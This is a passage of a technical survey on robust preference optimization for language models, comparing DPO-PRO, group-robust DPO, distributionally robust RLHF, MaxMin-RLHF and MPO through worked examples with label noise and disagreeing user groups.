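Take q = 0.7. At ρ = 0.04 the interval is [0.608, 0.792], and the gap shrinks from 0.847 to 0.440. With an even reference policy and β = 1, the policy answers A 60.8 percent of the time instead of 70 percent. At ρ = 0.25 the interval is [0.471, 0.929]. It contains 1/2, so the gap is zero and the policy keeps the reference policy's ratio between A and B. This happens for any ρ of about 0.19 or more. For other values of q, the gaps are as follows:

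| Share of labels for A | Gap without an adversary | Gap at ρ = 0.04 | Gap at ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.201 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.847 | 0.440 | 0 |
| 90% | 2.197 | 1.658 | 1.099 |
| 99% | 4.595 | 3.480 | 2.756 |

DPO-PRO can set a gap to exactly zero, whereas KLDPO with a fixed τ shrinks every gap by the same factor, but never to zero. Kim and colleagues show that their robust loss equals the DPO loss plus a penalty on the model's confidence. As long as the interval stays between 0 and 1, the penalty simplifies to √(ρq(1 − q)) × |g|. At g = 0 and q = 0.7, the DPO loss falls at a rate of 0.2 as g increases. The penalty rises at a rate of 0.09 when ρ = 0.04, which is too little to hold the gap at zero, and at a rate of 0.23 when ρ = 0.25, which is enough.

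The absolute value also puts a kink in the loss at g = 0, where both endpoints are equally bad for the learner. Training that starts at π_ref starts at this kink on every pair. Kim and colleagues break the tie by using the upper endpoint, so the first step depends on which response comes first in the data. At ρ = 0.25, that step increases the gap in favor of the first response, and later steps push it back toward zero. The optimum is unaffected, but the optimizer may oscillate around it if its steps are too large.

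When a pair has only one yes-or-no label, q is 0 or 1, the interval has zero width, and DPO-PRO reduces to plain DPO. If the developer still wants protection, Kim and colleagues suggest replacing 1 with 1 − ε and 0 with ε. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.04, the target gap for each such label is 1.658.

These formulas treat each pair separately, but pairs that share a response constrain one another. Suppose 70 percent prefer A to B, 70 percent prefer B to C, and 70 percent prefer A to C, with each comparison equally common and ρ = 0.04. Treated separately, each pair would have a gap of 0.440. But the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two, so at the robust optimum the A-B and B-C gaps are each 0.295 and the A-C gap is 0.590. The equivalence still holds, because robust reward modeling has the same constraint.

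### Maximum entropy and the pull toward the reference policy

The rule for the best gap is a case of a general result about logarithmic loss. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, consider a forecaster who announces a distribution q and incurs a loss of −log q(x) when outcome x occurs. The forecaster knows only that the true distribution lies in some closed, convex set. Under very general conditions, the forecast with the smallest worst-case expected loss is the distribution in the set with the highest entropy. No other forecast does as well, even though the forecaster may announce distributions outside the set.

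In preference learning, the outcome is the label and the forecast is σ(g). A yes-or-no label has its highest entropy at an even split, so the forecast with the lowest worst-case loss is the point of [a, b] closest to 1/2. At q = 0.7 and ρ = 0.04, this point is 0.608. The entropy there and the worst-case loss of the robust gap are both 0.669, compared with a worst-case loss of 0.689 for the unadjusted gap of 0.847. This forecast does not necessarily give the best worst-case return, which also depends on which response's reward the developer holds fixed.

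A 50-50 forecast for the label corresponds to equal implicit rewards, which keep the ratio between the two responses' probabilities the same as in π_ref, so the policy is even only if π_ref is. Stronger protection against label errors therefore makes the policy rely more on π_ref, even where π_ref is poor. Suppose that π_ref answers A only 5 percent of the time, 70 percent of annotators prefer A, and β = 1. Plain DPO raises A's share to 10.9 percent, while DPO-PRO raises it to 7.6 percent with ρ = 0.04 and leaves it at 5 percent with ρ = 0.25.

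## Does an adversary over prompts or groups change the optimal policy?

If an adversary can change only how often prompts or groups occur, the ordinary optimal policy remains optimal, provided that the policy is unrestricted and every prompt identifies its group. This is true whether the adversary acts on the preference loss, the RL objective, or both. However, the adversary can make other policies optimal too, including some that serve one group badly.

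### Group-robust DPO

Ramesh and colleagues designed Group Robust Preference Optimization for datasets that combine several groups of comparisons, such as answers from people in different countries or prompts on different topics. They abbreviate it to GRPO, which is also the usual abbreviation of an unrelated RL algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization. To avoid confusion, the survey *RLHF* (2025) calls the method GR-DPO, which is Ramesh and colleagues' name for the version with the DPO loss.

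In GR-DPO, the prompt names the group. Suppose that northern and southern users compare two answers to the question of whether social media platforms need stricter regulation. Answer A is in favor and answer B is against. The model then sees the question together with the words "northern user" or "southern user". Let x_g be the prompt x with the name of group g attached, and let D_g be the comparisons from that group. Reward fitting minimizes the worst-group loss,

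max over g of L(r; D_g),

and replacing r with the implicit reward gives the GR-DPO loss:

L_GR(π) = max over g of L_DPO(π; D_g).

Each group's data do not depend on the policy, so GR-DPO minimizes a worst-case preference loss over a fixed ambiguity set. It therefore has the same optimal policies as fitting a reward model to minimize the worst group's loss and then running ordinary RL.

Ramesh and colleagues rewrite the problem as a game in which the adversary chooses a weight α_g for each group:

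min over π of max over α of Σ_g α_g L_DPO(π; D_g).

The weights α are nonnegative and add up to one. For any fixed policy, the weighted sum of group losses is linear in α, so the adversary can maximize it by putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss. For log-linear policies and a uniform reference policy, the loss is also convex in the policy's parameters. Ramesh and colleagues use these properties to prove that the game has a Nash equilibrium, which is a policy and a set of weights such that neither player gains by changing only their own choice.

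Their algorithm updates the weights and the policy in turn. Let N be the number of comparisons in the dataset and N_g the number from group g. Each step of the algorithm does the following:

1. It draws a group with probability N_g/N, and then one comparison from that group.
2. It multiplies the group's weight by exp(η_α × (N/N_g) × loss), where η_α is a step size, and rescales all the weights to add up to one.
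3. It takes a gradient step on the loss of that comparison, scaled by the new weight times N/N_g.

The factor N/N_g makes up for how rarely the algorithm draws small groups. For example, suppose the north and the south have the same number of comparisons and each starts with a weight of 0.5. At π_ref, every comparison has a loss of log 2. With η_α = 0.5, the value in Ramesh and colleagues' synthetic experiments, drawing one northern comparison doubles the north's weight, and rescaling then gives the north 0.67 and the south 0.33. The policy's gradient step is then 1.33 times its usual size.

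Groups with a higher cumulative loss gain weight. For log-linear policies and convex, bounded losses, averaging the parameters over T steps gives a policy whose expected worst-group loss is within O(1/√T) of the minimum.

### Why the best policy for each prompt is also best for the worst mixture

An adversary over groups can also act on the RL objective. With a fixed reward r, the problem becomes

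max over π of min over g of E[E_π[r(x_g,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)],

where the outer expectation is over the prompts of group g.

Let V(x,π) be the KL-regularized objective at a single prompt. As in the derivation of the closed-form optimum, it equals

V(x,π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π(·|x)‖π_r(·|x)).

A KL divergence is never negative, so V(x,π) ≤ V(x,π_r) for every prompt and every policy. Averaging over prompts preserves the inequality, so π_r does at least as well as π under every mixture Q of prompts. The smallest average over a set U of mixtures therefore satisfies

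min over Q in U of E_Q[V(x,π)] ≤ min over Q in U of E_Q[V(x,π_r)].

So π_r is optimal against the adversary. The proof holds even if the worst mixture for π differs from the worst mixture for π_r. U can be any set of mixtures. For an adversary over groups, U consists of one mixture of prompts for each group.

The proof requires an unrestricted policy, because in a neural network a change that improves the answers to one prompt can worsen the answers to another.

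Shapiro's *Interchangeability principle and dynamic equations in risk averse stochastic programming* proves the general theorem. If a decision-maker can respond separately to each scenario, then minimizing the loss in each one is optimal under any monotone criterion. A criterion is monotone if it never improves when the loss in some scenario rises, which is true of both the average and the maximum.

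The same reasoning applies to the preference loss. Because each prompt identifies its group, an unrestricted policy can fit each group's labels without affecting its fit to any other group. A policy that minimizes the plain DPO loss therefore minimizes every group's loss, including the worst one, so it is also optimal for GR-DPO. Reweighting the groups can still improve a limited model, in which the groups share parameters and fitting one better can worsen the fit to another.

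### Ramesh and colleagues' Proposition 2

Since π_r also solves the robust RL problem, the formula that expresses the reward in terms of the policy does not change. Substituting it into the worst-group loss gives L_GR, whether or not the RL step has its own adversary. Ramesh and colleagues prove this as Proposition 2, which became Proposition 3.2 in the published version.

The wording of the proposition changed between the May 2024 preprint and the published version. In the preprint, Ramesh and colleagues describe substituting the formula into the non-robust reward loss. Taken literally, that produces the plain DPO loss, which does not single out the worst group. Their proof uses the worst-group loss, and the published proposition agrees with the proof. However, a sentence before the published proposition still describes the reward as learned in a non-robust way.

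An adversary in reward fitting leads to the GR-DPO loss, whether or not the RL step has a second adversary, while an adversary in the RL step alone leads to plain DPO. Ramesh and colleagues also conclude in their published introduction that naively applying group robustness to policy optimization brings no robustness benefit.

### Other optimal policies

In Lemma 4 of the preprint, Ramesh and colleagues call π_r "the optimal policy" for the robust RL problem, but their proof shows only that no policy has a better worst-group return. Another policy can match it, because a group that is not the worst off can lose some return without changing the minimum.

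Suppose that 70 percent of northern labels favor A and 90 percent of southern labels favor B. Let β = 1, let π_ref choose each answer with probability 0.5, and set the reward of each group's less popular answer to zero. Then A has a reward of 0.847 in the north, and B has a reward of 2.197 in the south. The closed-form optimum gives northern users A 70 percent of the time and southern users B 90 percent of the time. The KL-regularized return is log(5/3), or 0.51, in the north and log 5, or 1.61, in the south.

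The worst-group return is 0.51, and reaching it requires the 70 percent share in the north. In the south, any policy with a return of at least 0.51 is sufficient. That includes π_ref, which has a return of 1.10, and a policy that gives southern users their preferred answer only 28 percent of the time.

Which group has this slack depends on a constant that the preference data cannot determine. Adding 2 to both northern rewards changes no predicted label, but it raises the north's return to 2.51. The south is then the worst-off group and must get B exactly 90 percent of the time, while the north has the slack.

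GR-DPO leaves slack as well, though less of it in this example. At the plain DPO optimum the north has a loss of 0.611 and the south has a loss of 0.325. No policy can reduce the north's loss any further, and the south's loss can rise to 0.611 without affecting the maximum. The optimal shares under each objective are as follows:

| Objective | Northern answers that are A | Southern answers that are B |
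|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 70% | 90% |
| GR-DPO | 70% | 55.5% to 99.8% |
| Worst-group return | 70% | 28% to 100% |
| Worst-group return, northern rewards raised by 2 | 7% to 100% | 90% |

The last two rows hold fixed the reward that best fits the labels of each group.

The slack weakens the equivalence. GR-DPO and worst-group reward fitting followed by ordinary RL have the same set of optimal policies. If the RL step also has an adversary, every GR-DPO optimum with full support is still optimal for some best-fitting reward. But the robust RL problem can also have optima that do not minimize the GR-DPO loss, such as the policy that gives southern users B only 28 percent of the time. That policy's implicit reward favors A in the south, so it predicts most southern labels incorrectly.

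Shapiro shows that the extra solutions disappear if the criterion is strictly monotone, meaning that a higher cost in any scenario makes it worse. Every optimal plan must then be optimal in each scenario. The average is strictly monotone if every scenario has positive probability, but the maximum is not. In one of his examples, the decision-maker minimizes the larger of two costs, where the first is at least 0 and the second is at least 1. In an optimal plan, the second cost must be 1, but the first can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

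For the RL objective, the closed-form optimum π_r is unique if its worst mixture gives every prompt positive probability. Any other policy then has a lower return under that mixture, and so a lower worst-case return. A KL ball with a small enough radius satisfies this condition because its adversary reduces the probability of high-return prompts without eliminating them.

Slack can also matter during training. Once the south's loss is below the north's, the GR-DPO algorithm tends to reduce the south's weight, and its gradient steps for southern comparisons shrink. Training can then stop well short of the 90 percent share and still reach the minimum worst-group loss.

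Ramesh and colleagues propose a mixed objective that also fixes this, although they introduce it to protect average performance:

(1 − χ) Σ_g μ_g L_DPO(π; D_g) + χ max over g of L_DPO(π; D_g).

Here χ is a number between 0 and 1, and the μ_g are fixed group weights. If χ is less than 1 and every μ_g is positive, every group's loss always has positive weight in the objective. To be optimal, an unrestricted policy must then minimize every group's loss, so in the example only the shares of 70 and 90 percent are optimal.

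### If the prompt does not name the group

Now suppose northern and southern users ask the same question and the prompt does not reveal their group. The best policy answers A 70 percent of the time for the north and 10 percent of the time for the south. No single policy can do both, so the inequality behind the proof fails. An adversary that picks the group also picks the reward for a given prompt and response.

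The optimal policy then depends on whether the adversary acts on the preference loss or on the return. If both groups share one reward function, the worst-group preference loss is lowest at a reward gap of zero, so ordinary RL on the fitted reward returns π_ref, which answers A half the time. If the developer instead fits a separate reward for each group, again setting the less popular answer's reward to zero, the policy with the best worst-group return answers A 70 percent of the time.

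### Distributionally robust RLHF

Mandal and colleagues make both stages of RLHF robust without using groups. Their ambiguity set U contains every distribution within a distance ρ of the data, mainly in total variation. Reward fitting minimizes the worst-case preference loss for this set. The RL stage keeps the resulting reward r̂ and solves

max over π of min over Q in U of E[r̂(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))],

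where the prompt x comes from Q and the response y comes from π. Their robust version of DPO minimizes the worst-case preference loss directly over policies.

Mandal and colleagues describe their aim as robustness to a change in the prompts, but their ball is around the distribution of whole triples, each made up of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The adversary can therefore move up to ρ of the total probability from some triples to others. This can change which prompts and response pairs are common. It can also change the labels, if the data contain comparisons of the same two responses with opposite outcomes.

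In reward fitting, the changes to the labels can alter the optimum. Suppose again that northern and southern prompts are equally common and that each prompt names its group, and let ρ = 0.1. The adversary's best strategy is to use its entire budget on the south, moving 0.1 of the total probability from comparisons that B won to comparisons that A won. This reduces B's share of southern labels from 90 to 70 percent. The south's reward gap falls from 2.197 to a robust value of 0.847, which equals the north's unchanged gap.

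If the adversary could change only the mix of prompts, the plain reward fit would remain optimal, with gaps of 0.847 and 2.197. For an unrestricted policy, the protection in this example therefore comes entirely from letting the adversary change the labels.

In the RL stage, the policy generates the responses, so only the distribution of prompts matters. The prompt-by-prompt argument therefore applies, and the closed-form policy for r̂ is optimal at any radius. In the example, this policy gives northern users A 70 percent of the time and southern users B 70 percent of the time, with or without the second adversary. Robust DPO with the same ball has the same optimum. Mandal and colleagues use the same ρ in both stages, but if the policy is unrestricted, this solution would remain optimal with a different radius in the RL stage.

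Their algorithm for the RL stage shows why reweighting the prompts has no effect at the optimum. At each update, it samples a batch of prompts and generates a response to each with the current policy. It scores each response by r̂(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), chooses the weights within distance ρ of uniform that minimize the weighted score, and takes a weighted gradient step. At the closed-form optimum, every response to a prompt has the same score, β log Z(x), so the expected gradient is zero for each prompt, and so is any weighted sum of these gradients. Before training reaches the optimum, the weights do affect its path because they give larger updates to prompts with low scores.

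A total variation ball can also allow more than one optimal policy. In the example, each group has half the probability, so an adversary with ρ = 0.1 cannot eliminate either, and the RL stage has a unique optimum for r̂. In a dataset with thousands of equally common prompts, the same adversary can remove all probability from the tenth of them with the highest returns. The policy can then do worse on those prompts without lowering the robust objective, until their returns fall to the level of the best remaining prompts.

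### Separate limits for groups, prompts and labels

Jian and Yang give the adversary separate budgets in TPO, their version of robust DPO. One radius limits changes to the group weights, another to the prompts within a group, and a third to the labels for each response pair. The adversary can choose the worst labels for each pair first, then the worst prompts, and finally the worst group weights. Jian and Yang call this structure rectangular, meaning a choice at one level does not use up the budget at another.

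By the prompt-by-prompt argument, if each prompt belongs to one group, an unrestricted policy can minimize the worst-case label loss on every prompt separately. Averaging these losses over the worst prompts and groups does not change which policy is best on each prompt, so this policy is also optimal for the full problem, and only the label radius affects its answers.

With a label radius of 0.1 and the same known label shares, the adversary can reduce A's share in the north from 70 to 60 percent and B's share in the south from 90 to 80 percent. The corresponding policy gives northern users A 60 percent of the time and southern users B 80 percent of the time. With Mandal and colleagues' single ball at ρ = 0.1, both policy figures are 70 percent, because the adversary can concentrate the whole budget on southern labels.

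## What if the adversary chooses the reward that scores the policy?

If the adversary chooses the reward that scores the policy, the best policy still has a closed form, computed from the least-favorable reward in the ambiguity set. That reward is generally not the one that best predicts the preference labels, even when predictions are judged by their worst case. Except in special cases, then, neither plain DPO nor robust DPO finds the policy with the best worst-case return.

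### Why the objective subtracts a baseline

The developer looks for the policy that attains

max over π of min over r in R of E_π[r(x,y)] − E_base[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

R is the ambiguity set of rewards, and E_base is the expected reward of a fixed baseline policy. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) subtract E_base in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* to cancel the arbitrary constant in each reward, which preference data cannot determine. Otherwise, the adversary could choose a reward just because its constant is low.

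Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, instead remove the constant by allowing only reward functions whose expected value under the baseline policy equals a given number. This has the same effect as subtracting the baseline.

Any baseline removes the constant, but different baselines give different objectives. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) uses π_ref as the baseline, so its objective measures improvement over the starting model. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues use the responses that annotators preferred. Fixing B's reward at zero, as in the example of the hundred annotators, is equivalent to using a baseline that always answers B.

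Liu and colleagues also replace the hard boundary of R with a penalty. Their adversary may choose any reward in the model class, but the objective it minimizes includes the ordinary preference loss L(r), which is higher for rewards that fit the data badly.

### The saddle point

Write J(π,r) for the objective at one prompt with finitely many possible responses. Suppose that R is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, and compact, meaning closed and bounded once the arbitrary constant is fixed. J is linear in the reward and concave in the policy. Sion's minimax theorem then says that the order of the two players does not matter:

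max over π of min over r of J(π,r) = min over r of max over π of J(π,r).

On the right-hand side, the policy responds to a reward that is already fixed. This is the ordinary RL problem, whose optimum is π_r and whose value is β log Z_r. The adversary therefore looks for the reward that minimizes

β log Z_r − E_base[r].

Let r\* be that reward, v the common value of the two sides, and π\* a policy with the best worst-case return. π\* scores at least v against every reward in R, including r\*, and no policy scores more than v against r\*. So π\* is optimal for r\*. Because the KL penalty makes that optimum unique, π\* is the closed-form policy π_r\*.

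Liu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their objective under a slightly weaker condition than convexity. For any two rewards in the class and any weighting of them, the class must contain a single third reward that works for every policy, meaning that the objective at this reward is no higher than the weighted average of its values at the first two.

The first step of the DPO derivation requires a fixed reward. The saddle point provides one, r\*, so the closed form and its inversion apply to π\* and r\*. DPO's last two steps do not apply, because they select the reward by its fit to the labels, and here the adversary selects it.

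### Which reward is least favorable?

The inversion from the DPO derivation expresses the adversary's criterion in terms of policies. Replacing r by β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z_r cancels the two terms in Z and leaves

β log Z_r − E_base[r] = β KL(base‖π_r) − β KL(base‖π_ref).

Only the first term on the right depends on the reward, so the least-favorable reward is the one whose optimal policy is closest to the baseline, as measured by KL(base‖π_r). If the baseline is π_ref, the last term is zero and the adversary minimizes β KL(π_ref‖π_r), as Fisch and colleagues also derive. The KL penalty in RLHF, KL(π‖π_ref), has the policies in the opposite order.

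If the baseline is the optimal policy for some reward in R, it is therefore the policy with the best worst-case return. With π_ref as the baseline, this happens exactly when R contains a reward that rates all responses equally. Fisch and colleagues warn that too rich a set of rewards keeps the policy close to π_ref, and in this limiting case the policy is π_ref itself.

The criterion also determines the probability of a response that appears in no comparison, which plain DPO leaves undetermined. Suppose R lets the reward of such a response, C, vary over a wide range. The adversary then sets that reward so that the optimal policy answers C as often as the baseline does. With π_ref as the baseline, C keeps its original probability. If the baseline never answers C, the adversary makes C's reward as low as R allows, and the policy almost never answers C. Because the policy copies the baseline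 on responses that nobody has judged, there is reason to follow Liu and colleagues' advice to choose a baseline whose responses the data cover.

Robust reward modeling instead selects its reward by worst-case preference loss. That loss depends on the labels and on how often each pair occurs, while β, π_ref and any baseline affect only the later step from reward to policy. With worst-case return, the data affect the result only through the set R, and β, π_ref and the baseline all help determine which reward in R is least favorable.

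### Two responses and one uncertain preference

Suppose that A and B are the only responses, π_ref gives each half the time, and β = 1. The developer knows only that an annotator prefers A with probability between 0.2 and 0.9. A's reward minus B's then lies between log(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.386 and log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.197.

The interval contains one half, so robust DPO sets the gap to zero and its policy answers A 50 percent of the time.

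For the worst-case return, let p be the policy's probability of A, b the baseline's, and g the reward gap. The objective is

(p − b) × g − KL(π‖π_ref).

With β = 1 and an even π_ref, the optimal policy for gap g answers A with probability σ(g), which can be anything from 0.2 to 0.9. The adversary chooses the gap for which σ(g) is closest to b:

| Baseline | Least-favorable gap | Answers that are A | Worst-case return |
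|---|---|---|---|
| π_ref | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| A 70% of the time | 0.847 | 70% | −0.082 |
| Always B | −1.386 | 20% | −0.470 |
| Always A | 2.197 | 90% | −0.588 |

The policy that always answers B shows why the values can be negative. It matches its own baseline under every reward, but its distance from π_ref gives it a KL penalty of 0.693. Answering A 20 percent of the time reduces the penalty to 0.193 and lowers the reward by 0.277 when the gap is −1.386, for a total of −0.470. Staying at π_ref would score −0.693.

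As in the example of the hundred annotators, no comparisons could show which row is right. A developer who wants a policy at least as good as the starting model on every plausible reward has a reason to choose the π_ref row, because π_ref then scores zero and the best policy scores at least zero.

The row with a 70 percent baseline can arise in practice. If annotators compare only A and B, and 70 percent of them choose A, then A makes up 70 percent of the preferred responses. Using those responses as the baseline gives the same policy as plain DPO, but only because β = 1 and π_ref gives A and B equal probability. At β = 0.1, plain DPO answers A 99.98 percent of the time, while the policy with the best worst-case return still matches the baseline at 70 percent.

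With one pair of responses and π_ref as the baseline, robust DPO and worst-case return agree. Robust DPO picks the reward gap closest to zero, because that gap puts the label probability closest to one half. Worst-case return picks the same one, because KL(π_ref‖π_r) grows as the gap moves away from zero in either direction. With three responses, the objectives can disagree even with this baseline.

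### A list of rewards

The ambiguity set is often a finite list r_1, …, r_K, with one reward for each user group or trained reward model. A list of two or more different rewards is not convex, so Sion's theorem does not apply to it directly.

The remedy is to let the adversary mix. Give reward r_k a weight λ_k, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. Against a fixed policy, the adversary still does best with all the weight on one reward, as with the group weights in GR-DPO, so permitting mixtures does not change any policy's worst-case return. It does make the adversary's set convex. The saddle-point argument then gives the policy

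π\*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(Σ_k λ_k r_k(x,y)/β),

where λ minimizes β log Z − E_base for the mixed reward. The policy has the same return under every reward with positive weight, because the adversary would otherwise move weight toward the lower one.

### Averaging labels and averaging rewards

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) describes readers who disagree about the length of a summary. A version with two groups shows how worst-case preference loss differs from worst-case return. Let A be a long summary, B a short one and C a medium one. Group 1 has rewards (4, 0, 1) for A, B and C, and group 2 has rewards (0, 4, 1). The prompt does not reveal the group, and annotators in each group compare all pairs equally often. The reference policy π_ref, which is also the baseline, gives each summary probability one third, and β = 1.

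The Bradley–Terry model gives the following shares of labels:

| Comparison | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average share | Average reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 98.2% | 1.8% | 50% | 0 |
| A over C | 95.3% | 26.9% | 61.1% | 1 |
| B over C | 26.9% | 95.3% | 61.1% | 1 |

For robust DPO, the adversary chooses how to weight the two groups' comparisons. The worst-group loss of any reward is at least the average of its losses in the two groups. That average is the loss on labels with the average shares, so its minimum is at a gap of zero between A and B, and a gap between each of them and C of

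log(0.611/0.389) = 0.450.

This reward is the same for A and B, so its loss is 0.677 in both groups and on average. No reward can have a lower worst-group loss. The closed-form policy has weights e^0.450, e^0.450 and 1, or 1.569, 1.569 and 1, which normalize to (0.379, 0.379, 0.242). The change of variables guarantees that robust reward modeling followed by ordinary RL gives the same policy.

For worst-case return, the adversary mixes the rewards themselves. With weight λ on group 1, the mixed reward is

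(4λ, 4(1 − λ), 1).

Its baseline value is 5/3 for every λ, so the adversary only has to minimize

log Z = log[(e^(4λ) + e^(4−4λ) + e)/3].

The function is convex and has the same value at λ and 1 − λ, so its minimum is at λ = 1/2. The least-favorable reward is (2, 2, 1). The policy has weights e², e² and e, which normalize to probabilities (0.422, 0.422, 0.155).

Each policy is best only by its own standard:

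| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C | Worst-group preference loss | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|
| π_ref | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Robust DPO | 0.379, 0.379, 0.242 | 0.677 | 0.072 |
| Worst-case return | 0.422, 0.422, 0.155 | 0.699 | 0.097 |
| Group 1's own optimum | 0.936, 0.017, 0.047 | 2.485 | −2.376 |

The policy with the best worst-case return predicts the labels slightly worse than π_ref does. Its implicit rewards predict that 73 percent of readers prefer a long summary to a medium one, while the true average is 61 percent. But it is the better policy if the rewards measure how much readers benefit.

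The gap arises because the logistic function flattens out. Group 1 rates A above C by 3 and group 2 rates it below C by 1, so the average difference is 1. A difference of 3 puts the share of labels favoring A only 45 percentage points above an even split, and a difference of −1 puts it 23 points below. The strong preference therefore counts for about twice as much as the weak one, instead of three times as much. If all rewards were a tenth as large, the logistic function would be nearly straight over their range. Averaging labels would then give a difference of 0.099 between A and C, and averaging rewards would give 0.1.

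According to Shirali and colleagues, the same approximation is why plain DPO does not maximize the users' average reward. They show that plain DPO with unlimited data ranks responses by their Borda count, the probability of winning against an alternative drawn from the dataset. The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives the developer collected. In one of their examples, raising the frequency of a third response from 2 to 4 percent reverses the order of the other two. The two objectives here differ in a similar way, because changing how often pairs occur can change the worst-case preference loss but not the groups' rewards.

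Different criteria can still lead to the same policy. Shirali and colleagues' original example includes a third group, whose reward is 1 for medium summaries and 0 for the others. With π_ref as the baseline, an adversary can weight the three groups 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 to produce a reward that is equal for all summaries. It can also weight their comparisons so that the labels for every pair split 50-50 on average. Optimizing worst-case return and running robust DPO therefore both produce π_ref. Ordinary RL on the average reward produces the medium summary 26 percent of the time, and plain DPO on the pooled labels produces it 34 percent of the time.

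### Swapping the players on the original list

The order of play matters if the adversary must choose a single reward from the list instead of a mixture. In the two-group example, if the adversary chooses first, the policy can tailor its answers to the group whose reward was chosen and score 1.301. If the policy moves first, the best score it can guarantee is 0.097. Allowing mixtures lowers the first score to 0.097 and leaves the second unchanged.

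Fisch and colleagues overlook this difference in their Theorem 2. They define R as a finite list of reward models and state that the best policy for the worst-case return is whichever of π_1, …, π_K has the lowest KL(π_ref‖π_k), where each π_k is optimal for one reward model. Their proof exchanges the maximum and the minimum because the objective is linear in the reward, but the exchange also needs a convex set of rewards.

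In the example, both groups' policies are equally far from π_ref, so the policy selected under the theorem is either (0.936, 0.017, 0.047) or its mirror image. The first is nearly ideal for group 1 but has a return of −2.376 for group 2. Keeping π_ref would be much better for the worst-off group.

The error can also occur with two responses. If the list contains only the gaps −1.386 and 2.197, the theorem gives the policy that answers A 20 percent of the time, which has a worst-case return of −0.852. The best policy answers A half the time and has a worst-case return of zero.

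The theorem holds if R is convex and compact, or if R is a list that contains the least-favorable mixture. For example, if the list contains reward gaps of 0.5 and 2, every mixture has a gap between them, so the gap closest to zero, 0.5, is already on the list. The theorem can fail when reward models disagree about which response is better, and such disagreement is the reason for using several models.

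### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply worst-case return to groups of users with different preferences. Their method first learns one reward model per group, then looks for a single policy that maximizes

min over groups u of E_π[r_u(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

The developer often does not know which annotator belongs to which group, so Chakraborty and colleagues use an expectation-maximization procedure. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that best fits their labels, refits each model on its assigned annotators, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

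In the RL stage, each iteration finds the group with the lowest expected reward under the current policy and makes a PPO update toward that group's reward. In the summary example, an update toward group 1 leaves group 2 worst off, so the next update favors group 2. Over many small updates, each group receives about half, which matches the least-favorable weights even though the algorithm never computes them. For an unrestricted policy, updating toward the worst-off group in small enough steps is a standard way to maximize a minimum of concave functions, but this does not guarantee the same result for PPO on a neural network.

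The objective has no baseline, so it depends on the additive constant in each reward model. Suppose the reward model for group 1 in the summary example gives rewards that are all 2 points higher, at (6, 2, 3). Group 1 now appears better off, and the optimal policy shifts from (0.422, 0.422, 0.155) to (0.185, 0.685, 0.131). Subtracting each group's expected reward under any fixed baseline policy would cancel the extra 2 points.

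Chakraborty and colleagues tested MaxMin-RLHF on the language model Tulu2-7B, using GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators in each of three datasets. GPT-4 also compared the trained models' answers to 50 prompts with the original model's answers. MaxMin-RLHF won between 54.5 and 57.5 percent of the comparisons for the worse-off group. RLHF with a single reward model won 52 to 54 percent when the groups were equally large, but only 45 to 46 percent when one group had ten times as many annotators as the other.

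The large difference in the unbalanced case supports learning separate rewards. The difference in the balanced case is weak evidence because 50 prompts are too few to reliably detect a gap of a few percentage points. Chakraborty and colleagues did not compare their method with robust DPO, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain requires optimizing worst-case return and how much any method that protects the smaller group would achieve.

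A group's population share does not appear in the objective, but it affects the results in practice. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that MaxMin-RLHF produced worse responses for a minority as its share of the data fell, and that the minority needed a share of about 20 percent to approach parity. A likely reason is that a reward model trained on few comparisons is inaccurate, and maximizing the minimum over inaccurate rewards may not help the minority.

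### Combining policies trained with DPO

The saddle point also suggests how to use DPO for this problem. Since each group's optimal policy is π_k ∝ π_ref exp(r_k/β), the policy for a mixture of rewards is a weighted geometric mean of the groups' policies:

π\*(y|x) ∝ Π_k π_k(y|x)^(λ_k).

A developer can therefore train one policy per group with plain DPO and then search for the weights. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. Its algorithm starts with equal weights, samples responses from π_ref, estimates how the logarithm of the normalizing sum changes with each weight, and adjusts the weights to reduce that logarithm, with no further RL. In the summary example, the groups' policies are (0.936, 0.017, 0.047) and (0.017, 0.936, 0.047), and their equally weighted geometric mean, after rescaling, is (0.422, 0.422, 0.155).

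Wang and colleagues remove the arbitrary constants without choosing a baseline policy. They subtract β log Z_k from each reward, which leaves the implicit reward of π_k. The KL-regularized return for group k then becomes

−β KL(π‖π_k).

This is the group's loss relative to the policy that would be best for that group alone. Maximizing the minimum of these returns gives the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which generally differs from the policy that maximizes the worst-case return relative to a baseline. Suppose that 20 percent of one group and 90 percent of another prefer A to B, with β = 1 and an even π_ref. With π_ref as the baseline, the policy that maximizes the worst-case return answers A half the time. MPO's policy answers A 58 percent of the time, which gives both groups a regret of 0.35. The two methods agree in the summary example because Z is the same for both groups.

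Xiong and Singh plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its regularized returns on the different objectives, and define a target region where every coordinate is at least c. Their algorithm moves toward this region by solving a series of problems with fixed weights, and the solution to each is the geometric mean. They prove a connection to MaxMin-RLHF when c is close to the highest worst-case return any policy can reach.

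These methods apply the equivalence between DPO and RLHF to each group separately. They do not show that one DPO loss on the pooled comparisons solves the worst-case problem. A direct loss for that problem would have to include the choice of baseline and the ambiguity set.

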